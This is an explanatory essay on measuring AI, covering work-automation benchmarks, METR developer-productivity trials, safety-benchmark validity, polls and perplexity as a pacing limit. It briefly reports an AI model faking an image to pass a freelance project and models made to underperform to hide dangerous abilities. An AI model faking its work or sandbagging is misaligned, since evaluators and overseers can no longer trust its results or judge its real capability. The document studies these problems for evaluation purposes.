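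The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, then tested it on two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems still do badly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, but if the index switched to AI judging to save money, the score could more than double without any improvement in the models.

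METR's time horizons use the time a human professional needs as a measure of a task's difficulty. On these freelance projects, however, AI success did not fall as that time went up. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes. This evidence suggests that human working time is a poor guide to difficulty across freelance work as a whole, though it may be a good one in software.

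### Why productivity has not followed

The best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while productivity across the economy changed little. People usually explain the gap by saying either that AI can already do much of this work but employers have been slow to use it, or that the tests leave out what makes real work difficult.

Release timing and low automation rates explain part of the gap without either of those explanations. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so productivity figures for the first three quarters of that year can't reflect it. Until the summer, the highest published automation rate was 4.2%. When the best available agent fails on about 19 out of 20 projects, the economy should not show large gains from replacing freelancers. It could still gain from AI that helps people work faster, which the index doesn't measure.

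Some evidence points to slow adoption. Only about a quarter of US businesses reported using AI in early October 2026. But the leading AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, so customers are not reluctant overall. The companies' revenue of $30 billion at the end of 2025 was still about a thousandth of annual US output.

Some apparent slowness in adopting AI may be sensible. Suppose a client had spent the full $150 on every project with Fable 5 in July. At a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a human professional, and someone would still have had to identify the acceptable results. At 41.3% and the same budget, the cost would fall to about $360, so a client who waited until November may have judged the technology correctly.

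The evidence that tests differ from real work is more direct. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Slow adoption can't explain these failures, because Epoch's staff had set up the tasks to see whether AI could do them. But Epoch is a small research organisation with unusual work, so the results may not carry over to a hospital or an insurer.

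Hong and colleagues give another reason for the gap between benchmarks and economic impact, besides easy grading and training for particular tests: designers often choose tasks to distinguish new models from old ones, without comparing either with people.

The Remote Labor Index avoids much of this, but it leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. Every brief had to contain enough information to finish the job. Finding out what a client wants is a large part of many jobs, and an agent that scored 100% on the index might still be bad at it.

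Both explanations can be true at once, and national productivity figures can't separate them. If AI could do 40% of some type of work and employers used it for a tenth of that, AI would do 4% of the work. It would also do 4% if it could really do only 8% and employers used it for half of that. More detailed data would distinguish the two cases.

| Data to collect | If adoption is slow | If the tests are unlike real work |
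|---|---|---|
| Output of similar teams, some of which get AI agents at random | Teams with agents produce much more | Teams with agents gain little, however much they use them |
| Share of AI work that employers accept without corrections | Close to the test score | Far below the test score |
| Freelance orders and prices in each category | Small falls, mainly where AI scores well | Changes unrelated to AI's scores |

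The freelance data would be the easiest to gather, since the platforms already record every order, and they would provide a direct test of the index. When the index launched, AI did best at audio editing, logos and simple data visualisations, so demand for human freelancers should weaken there before it does in architecture. If demand doesn't weaken in that order, the index is a poor leading indicator even for the market it is based on.

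So far, the evidence suggests that tests overstate how much work AI can take over, but it is still unclear how much slow adoption matters. A rise in the index gives an employer good reason to repeat its own trials, though it is a weak basis for predicting how many jobs will disappear.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

The same doubt about construct validity applies to tests of safety. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 critical studies published between 2014 and 2024. They report that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. If a model scores better on a safety test only because it understands the questions better, a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Some studies also found that developers can make models underperform on purpose, which would hide a dangerous ability. Eriksson and colleagues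 selected papers whose main subject was the flaws of benchmarks, so their review is useful for identifying possible flaws but can't show how common they are.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks the designers had defined in advance. Just two look for failures that nobody had anticipated. About 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates, which count a rude reply the same as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels.

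The rate of harm in use depends on how often the tested subject comes up, as well as on a system's failure rate in the test. Suppose two chatbots each fail 2% of a benchmark's questions about self-harm. One is a companion app on which one message in 1,000 raises the subject, and the other is a shopping assistant on which one in 10,000 does. If they fail as often in real conversations as in the test, the companion app will give 20 bad replies per million messages and the shopping assistant two. Yu and colleagues make a similar calculation and find that systems with nearly equal scores can differ tenfold in risk.

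Records of actual harm are another way to check what the tests cover. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* classifies 1,331 incidents involving children by the failure that most directly led to each.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse, such as making sexual images of classmates | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour, such as errors and fabrication | 196 | 15% |
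| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The paper concludes that testing models is not enough to anticipate the harms that news reports and court cases most often describe. In one case, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make nude images of girls at their school. The app did what its users wanted, and the girls had never used it. In another, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. An accuracy test might have caught the error, but it would not have shown that armed police would handcuff a student before anyone checked the picture.

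The numbers are weaker evidence than the cases. Two people coded the incidents, and the paper acknowledges that their agreement on the type of failure was too low for firm conclusions. The boundaries between categories are also debatable. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The paper classifies this as a deployment failure, but a benchmark that gave the model the user's age could have tested for it.

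Incidents are an imperfect way to judge benchmarks, because a failure that developers find and fix before release never becomes an incident. A small share of model failures among recorded incidents could mean that benchmarks test for the wrong failures, or that testing has already prevented many of the harms that benchmarks cover. The paper doesn't compare any model's benchmark scores with its later incidents, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require data on each model's safety scores at release, how much it was used, and the harms that followed, and no public dataset has all three.

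### Average and worst-case behaviour

Most benchmarks report a model's average success rate. But for a nurse who relies on a dosing tool, whether it ever fails on an ordinary case matters just as much. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

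The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model would answer all four versions in a group correctly on all four tries at each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5's gap to the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, widened from 6.6 percentage points on a single try to 29.4 points on the group measure.

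Most of the wrong answers across all 18 models came from misreading images. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text, so paying for a model's slower setting may not make it read charts or scans reliably.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, which makes the test harder for AI than an ordinary set of easy questions. The 86% therefore isn't an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. A single person answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested people on repeated tries.

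The leading models' mistakes cluster on particular questions, and this pattern is more informative than the percentage they got right. Because of the clustering, they got all 16 tries right much more often than the roughly 61% expected if each try had an independent 97% chance of success. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three. A benchmark that included only one of those three would have missed the problem.

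The way a model's failures cluster affects who bears the risk. Suppose 1,000 people in distress each send a chatbot 100 messages, and it answers 1% of all the messages dangerously. If the failures are spread at random, about 630 people will get at least one dangerous reply. If the chatbot fails only with the ten people who write in a particular dialect, and fails every time, those ten will get all 1,000 dangerous replies. The benchmark score is 99% in both cases. Developers could show the difference by publishing the share of scenarios in which a model ever fails, along with its average score.

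## What measured records and people's own reports can each show

Server logs can show a health service how many people use a companion chatbot and for how long, but the service has to ask them whether they feel less lonely. Supporters of objective indicators point out that anyone can check a log, and that two analysts who apply the same rule to the same payroll file will get the same number. People's answers about their own lives can change with their mood or the wording of the question. Supporters of subjective indicators reply that some of AI's most important effects exist only in people's experience. No log records whether patients trust a doctor who relies on software, whether people felt treated with dignity when a program rejected their benefits claims, or whether workers still find meaning in their work.

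The argument over whether to use measured records or people's own reports is decades old. Raymond Bauer's *Social Indicators* (1966), which grew out of a NASA project on how the space programme was affecting American society, called for regular statistics on social change like those governments already had on the economy. Some researchers then concentrated on figures such as income and housing, while others asked people how satisfied they were. In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended using both. It advised statistical offices to ask people how they rate their lives, what they feel from day to day and what matters to them.

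The reliability of people's reports depends on what they are reporting. Workers know best whether they are lonely, and they can say fairly accurately how long they worked yesterday. Their estimates of how long that work would have taken without AI are much less reliable, because nobody observed it being done that way.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known evidence of this weakness comes from a randomised trial by METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizons. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss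 then decided whether they could use it. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the easy tasks and made it look faster than it was. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
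| Developers' forecast before each task | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Trial result | 19% more |

For a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought afterwards that they had needed 80 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate is 119.

The trial's task times were also self-reported, and METR had screen recordings of much of the work. The developers therefore gave usable reports of how long tasks took but badly misjudged how much AI had helped. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

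The recordings suggest that the time went to writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing what the AI produced. These took up a larger share of developers' time when they used AI, while writing code and looking things up took a smaller share. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this unclear.

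A trial of 16 people can't show how AI affects programmers in general. The confidence interval for the extra time taken with AI ran from 2% to 39%, and the projects were unusually large and mature, averaging more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up work on new or unfamiliar projects. In a note on communicating its results, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust summary than the claim that AI slows developers down.

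### Why the follow-up could not settle the matter

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task times by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so the true effect could have been zero in both cases.

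METR thinks the real gains were probably larger than it measured, because developers' reluctance to work without AI affected who joined the study and which tasks they submitted. Some refused to join because they would have to do half their work without it, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

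Suppose AI cuts one of a developer's jobs from 20 hours to two, while her nine other jobs take two hours each with or without AI. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If she leaves the 20-hour job out of the experiment, the measured effect is zero.

The recorded times also became less reliable, because developers who set an AI agent to work often turned to something else while they waited and then struggled to say how long either job had taken. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 20% speed-up under deliberately generous assumptions about selection, but its author does not offer this figure as a best guess.

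The 19% slowdown does not establish how today's tools affect developers' speed. The trial predates agents that can work alone for hours, and by November 2026 METR had concluded that AI probably explained most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Faster coding still may not mean faster delivery of good software. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites findings from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, that link AI adoption to both higher output and greater instability.

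### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 US and UK scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If a scientist works 40 hours and reports saving seven, that implies the same work would have taken 47 hours without AI, a reduction of 15%. The developers in METR's study believed AI had reduced their working time by even more, 20%, when it had actually made their work take longer.

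The scientists may still be right, because their tools were more than a year newer than the developers' and they used them for different work. But an error as large as the developers' would more than cancel the reported saving, so the survey can't establish that AI frees seven hours. It does show that scientists believe they benefit a great deal from AI, which helps explain why nearly half of them use it every day.

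Other answers in the survey are more reliable because they don't require anyone to imagine a world without AI. For example, scientists can see their own backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 41% of them said it had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, hours saved at the desk may not lead to more discoveries. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less in the lab.

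Google staff co-led that survey, and Google sells the Gemini models. OpenAI has a similar commercial interest in its own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), in which 98% of scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study also analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. These logs are better evidence of how scientists work with AI than the study's survey responses, but neither can show whether discoveries are arriving faster.

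A survey's answer options can also make people appear to expect a saving. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews, people estimating how much time they would save could choose only positive ranges, so everyone who answered was recorded as expecting a saving. On another question that allowed for other views, 17.5% found the tool about as efficient as their usual methods and 11.1% found it less efficient.

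The word "saved" is ambiguous too. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a "stopwatch view", which times the task with and without the tool, with a "ledger view", which compares the two workflows up to the point where somebody uses the result. If AI helps an analyst finish a memo an hour sooner but a colleague then spends 90 minutes correcting it, the hour saved on the stopwatch view becomes half an hour lost on the ledger view. A company survey described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) comes closer to the ledger view. Employees could report a negative number of hours saved and, in a separate question, how much time they had lost to colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated.

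Speed can also rise much more than the value of the work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of a week, even though the project had little need for one.

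METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents were far from typical.

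Dramatic accounts are useful for finding out what people do with AI. A developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) finished a 90-page document, including the review, in two days instead of two weeks. That could give an employer a reason to test AI on long documents, but it doesn't show how much time other staff would save.

### How wording changes a poll

Opinion polls avoid the counterfactual problem because people can report their own views, but their results depend even more on wording. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found in late September that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast. Another 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned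 that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

Yet when pollsters asked Americans an open question at the end of 2025 about the country's most important problem, only 0.625% named computers or technological advancement. Opinion may have shifted in the following months, but the questions also measure different things. The first two polls asked about AI directly, while the open question shows what people think of unprompted. Someone can believe that AI threatens humanity and still name the cost of living as the main problem.

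How survey answers are grouped also affects the headline figure. If 30% of people were very concerned and 43% somewhat concerned, a campaign group could report that 73% were concerned, while an AI company could report that 30% were very concerned, and both would be accurate.

Surveys can show a trend only if they ask the same question and offer the same answer choices each time. If next year's survey dropped "about right" from the AP-NORC question, the 27% who chose it would have to choose another answer. If two thirds of them chose "too fast", the share giving that answer would rise from 64% to 82% without anyone changing their mind. The US Census Bureau's figures on business use of AI jumped in much the same way after it reworded its question in November 2025.

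Even identical questions produce small changes by chance. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such polls is larger:

√(2.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.1 points

A rise from 64% to 67% could therefore be noise. The pollster should also recruit people the same way and ask the questions in the same order each time, because earlier questions can influence later answers. Even then, people may be answering about different things when the wording is identical, because many people asked about "AI" in 2021 would have thought of robots or recommendation software, and today they probably think of chatbots and agents.

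Asking people to recall the past is less reliable than asking them at the time. METR's respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 in March 2027. All three figures come from one survey, so the apparent trend may partly reflect how current enthusiasm or disappointment colours people's memory of last year. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecast for 2027 with what they report then. Expert forecasts are also subjective, but many can eventually be scored for accuracy.

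### When the feeling is the outcome

For loneliness or depression, a person's own report is the outcome that matters, and researchers can still study it with a randomised trial. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and put the rest on a waiting list.

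The trial measured depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among participants given Therabot and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. Without the waiting list as a comparison, the trial would have credited the chatbot with the whole 6.1 points instead of the difference of 3.5.

Researchers divide such a difference by the typical spread between people to get an effect size, which can be compared across scales. Changes in scores had a standard deviation of about 6.1 points, so the simple calculation is 3.5 / 6.1 ≈ 0.57. The trial's published effect sizes for depression are larger, at 0.85 to 0.90, presumably because they come from a statistical model. An effect of 0.5 is usually called medium and 0.8 large, so the choice of method alone changes the description from medium to large.

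Participants knew whether they had Therabot, and people who expect help may report feeling better. Clinicians also supervised its replies. The result is good evidence that a carefully designed and supervised chatbot can help, but it doesn't apply to general chatbots or companion apps.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues studied ordinary use of ChatGPT in a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the difference shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended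 ones.

The most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend with it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people more or less lonely.

Wellbeing scales can miss long-term changes because people adapt. A man who has grown used to seeing nobody may stop describing himself as lonely. Asking how many friends he saw last month would reveal the change, but asking only about contact would miss people who feel lonely among friends. This is a reason to ask about both, as the Stiglitz commission recommended for quality of life in general.

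### The judgment inside objective figures

Objective figures also depend on people's decisions. Editors of incident databases decide whether a near miss counts as harm, and human judges decide whether an AI's work on the Remote Labor Index would satisfy a client.

The measured slowdown in METR's trial also relies on a subjective estimate. On the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the published figure is 19% because the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder by chance, and the researchers adjusted for this. They measured difficulty by the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take. This was sensible because the developers made the forecasts before the tasks were randomly assigned, and the forecasts predicted the actual times fairly well.

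The real advantage of an objective indicator is that the judgments behind it are written down, so others can find mistakes in them. Lijo proposed a benchmark for time savings in April 2026 and by October had discovered that one of its metrics counted some work twice, because it added the time spent redoing faulty work to completion times that already included it. Survey researchers can get some of the same advantage by publishing the exact questions they asked, how they grouped the responses and who declined to answer.

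### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. For example, if a company rewards staff for hours saved with AI, they will soon report many hours saved, whether or not the savings are real. A dispute between two AI companies in late 2026 shows how the law could apply to a measure of AI itself.

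In November, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their AI progress using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI's abilities come mainly from learning to predict text. He also suggested that developers could agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they were better able to understand and monitor AI.

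A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average penalty for the tokens that actually come next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A better model has a lower loss. If a model always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely options.

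Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so it misses any gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

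| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss is an imperfect measure of capability, a problem of construct validity that would exist even if every company behaved honestly.

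Kaplan's other two objections are cases of Goodhart's law. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, explains that a developer could easily avoid the limit by making the loss worse without weakening the model. The limit is meant to make AI safer, but it could also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

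Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of cheating in which a developer builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might look like ordinary engineering choices, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

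That choice already makes companies hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a one-in-four chance. One treats the word as a single token and has a loss of 1.39 per token. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a one-in-two chance, and has a loss of 0.69 per token, even though both models predict the word equally well.

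Perplexity can still be useful for monitoring, and Pachocki never proposed relying on it alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) values it mainly for tracking one company's models over time. Larsen and colleagues would still support a limit if a reasonable third party enforced it and others could amend the rules.

Kaplan would also track how capable models are once all their training is finished, how well they can escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies could try to game these measures too. A limit would give developers a reason to make a model look less capable than it is, the opposite of their usual incentive with benchmarks, so auditors would have to look for hidden ability. Kaplan's proposal to place outside auditors inside the companies addresses this more directly than any choice of metric.

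### Which indicator suits which question

The typical errors below are the ones to check for before comparing one year with the next.

| Indicator | Question it answers best | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | What can the system do under fixed conditions? | Developers train for the test, or the tasks differ from real use |
| Incident record | What kinds of harm have already happened? | Changes in reporting look like changes in harm |
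| Usage log | What do people do with AI, and how often? | The log leaves out other products and what happens afterwards |
| Official statistic | How many people does a change affect? | Other causes hide AI's effect or look like it |
| Randomised trial | Did AI cause the difference? | Participants or tasks drop out, and the tools are old by publication |
| Self-reported time saving | Do people think AI helps, and with what? | People misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI |
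| Wellbeing scale | How do people feel? | People adapt, or report the improvement they expected |
| Opinion poll with fixed answers | What do people think when asked about AI? | New wording or answer options look like a change of opinion |
| Open-ended poll question | What is already on people's minds? | Low numbers look like a lack of concern |
| Expert forecast | What might happen before data exist? | Forecasters share the same blind spot |

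## How an organisation can combine the sources

An organisation that follows several kinds of evidence has to decide whether to merge them into one index, using weights it chooses, or show them on one page as separate series, each in its own unit.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 insurance study, tried the first approach. It built one index of incidents and another of usage for 2023 to 2025, aiming for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven.

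| Index | Component series | Value in 2025 (2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database; OpenAI's content-moderation figures; Anthropic's account bans and content reports; lawsuits over generative AI | 3.77 |
| Usage | Monthly Gemini users; weekly ChatGPT users; daily ChatGPT messages; tokens processed; business spending on AI models, counted twice | 19.26 |

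Over two years, incidents grew 3.77-fold and usage grew 19.26-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

To test this result, the authors recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and it still fell to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. They then removed two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, and the incident index then reached 145.8 because the remaining company figures have large gaps in 2023.

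These tests are good evidence that usage grew faster than recorded incidents, but weaker evidence about how much safer AI became. Incidents in the database fell by 91% relative to business spending over the two years, whereas the only comparison within a single company shows OpenAI's moderation actions falling by about 12% relative to ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025.

The study treats the incident index as the weaker of the two. It mixes harms that happened, misuse that companies stopped and allegations not yet proved in court. It can also be biased upward or downward. A company that improves its detection will ban more accounts even if misuse stays the same, while waning press coverage would lower the database's count. The study also notes that three yearly values are too few to establish a statistical trend.

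A single ratio can depend heavily on choices about what to count. In 2024 OpenAI removed a large number of shared links when it withdrew a feature, and those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year. Excluding them from the ratio was sensible, but a reader who saw only the ratio wouldn't know they had been excluded.

The weights are hard to reconstruct too. The appendix describes the incident index as a simple average of four series, yet removing the AI Incident Database raises it from 3.77 to 5.94. With a simple average, the database's own value would have to be:

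4 × 3.77 − 3 × 5.94 ≈ −2.7

A count can't be negative, so the calculation must involve some other step, probably to deal with the missing 2023 figures.

Supporters of a single index argue, with good reason, that a board will read one line when it won't read nine, and that a common scale makes it possible to compare years, departments or countries. But the weights can determine whether the index rises or falls. Suppose staff reports of errors rise by 50% while patient complaints fall by 40%. With equal weights, the index rises by 5%. If complaints count double, it falls by 10%.

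Composite indices work better when their parts measure much the same thing, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which links benchmarks through models tested on several of them. Bans, lawsuits and injuries share no such common quantity. A ratio of incidents to usage also gives a wrong refund the same weight as a death, even though the insurance study reports that the worst cases have become more serious since 2022. Separate series are the better choice for most organisations. If a board insists on a headline figure, the components and weights should appear beside it.

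### From questions to a routine

A hypothetical health service uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' messages and flag the urgent ones. Staff check each draft before sending it. All figures for this service are invented.

The service begins with a few monitoring questions. The main one is, "In each calendar year, how many patients per 100,000 messages are harmed by an error in a reply the assistant drafted?" Another covers a slow effect: "How many of the staff who answer messages can still write safe replies without the assistant, when tested each spring?" Every question adds work each year, so three questions that last ten years are more useful than a dozen that staff abandon after one year.

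It then chooses sources for each question, and records the version and the known bias of each source. For the main question, the record might look like this:

| Kind of source | What the service uses | Version to record | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of 300 stored messages that get a safe draft, as judged by two clinicians | Model, test set and scoring guide | Scores near 100% hide further change |
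| Exposure | Number of AI-drafted replies sent | Rule for what counts as AI-drafted | Counts messages rather than patients |
| Incidents | The service's own harm reports, plus a public database for unfamiliar failures | Reporting form and date of the database copy | Patients and staff miss some harms |
| Forecast | Ten staff members' probability that next year's rate will exceed 3 per 100,000 | Wording and date | Forecasters work from the same information |
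| Survey | "In the past month, did you correct a draft that could have harmed a patient?" | Wording and answer options | Staff who are more alert report more |

The health service needs its own definition of a near miss, because a public one may not fit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, so a built-in safeguard that works as designed doesn't qualify. It also defines an AI system broadly enough to include its human operators and workflows. A nurse who catches a dangerous draft during the routine check is arguably part of the system, so the case might not qualify for the database, but the health service should log it.

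The service should then set thresholds, and the action each one triggers, before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad figure. If a single death or lasting injury is linked to a draft, the service might stop the assistant that same day from answering messages on that subject. A test score below 90% might block the release of a new version. If the share of staff reporting near misses rises by 15 percentage points, clinicians might audit a random sample of drafts.

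The service needs to calculate its thresholds for incident counts, because small numbers vary a lot by chance. In its first year it recorded six incidents in 200,000 messages, or 3.0 per 100,000. It expects 500,000 messages in the second year, which at the same rate would mean an average of 3.75 incidents per quarter. If an outside review began whenever a quarter had six or more incidents, chance alone would trigger at least one review in over half of all years. With a threshold of nine, that would happen in about one year in 17. With the higher threshold, the service would take longer to detect a real problem, so it also needs the rule for single severe cases.

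The last step is to set review dates. The service might check its counts every quarter and its questions once a year, with an extra review whenever the provider changes the model. Goodhart's law suggests that staff would report fewer incidents if managers' bonuses depended on the incident count, so the service should keep the count out of bonuses.

### What a handful of incidents can show

In the second year, the health service recorded nine incidents in 500,000 messages. The number of incidents rose by half, but the rate fell by 40%, from 3.0 to 1.8 per 100,000 messages. A manager might conclude that the assistant had become 40% safer.

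With so few incidents, that conclusion is premature. If incidents occur independently, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is:

0.6 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/6 + 1/9)) ≈ 0.2 to 1.7

The true rate could have fallen by about 80% or risen by about 70%, so the figures are too uncertain to establish a trend. The number of messages hardly narrows this range, which depends almost entirely on the 15 incidents. The service should report both counts and both rates, and say that the direction of change is unknown.

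That formula doesn't work when one of the counts is zero. In this case a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit. If no events occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit for the rate is about 3/n. It comes from finding the rate p at which a run of n trials without an event would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Suppose nobody died because of an AI-drafted reply in the second year. The upper limit is then 3 in 500,000 messages, or 0.6 per 100,000. So a year with no deaths is compatible with an average of three a year at the current volume. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed every death and linked it to the reply.

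### When the sources disagree

In the third year, the health service again handles 500,000 messages. The assistant's score on the stored messages rises from 91% to 96%, and incidents hardly change, from nine to ten. But 90 out of 200 staff report correcting a dangerous draft in the past month, up from 40.

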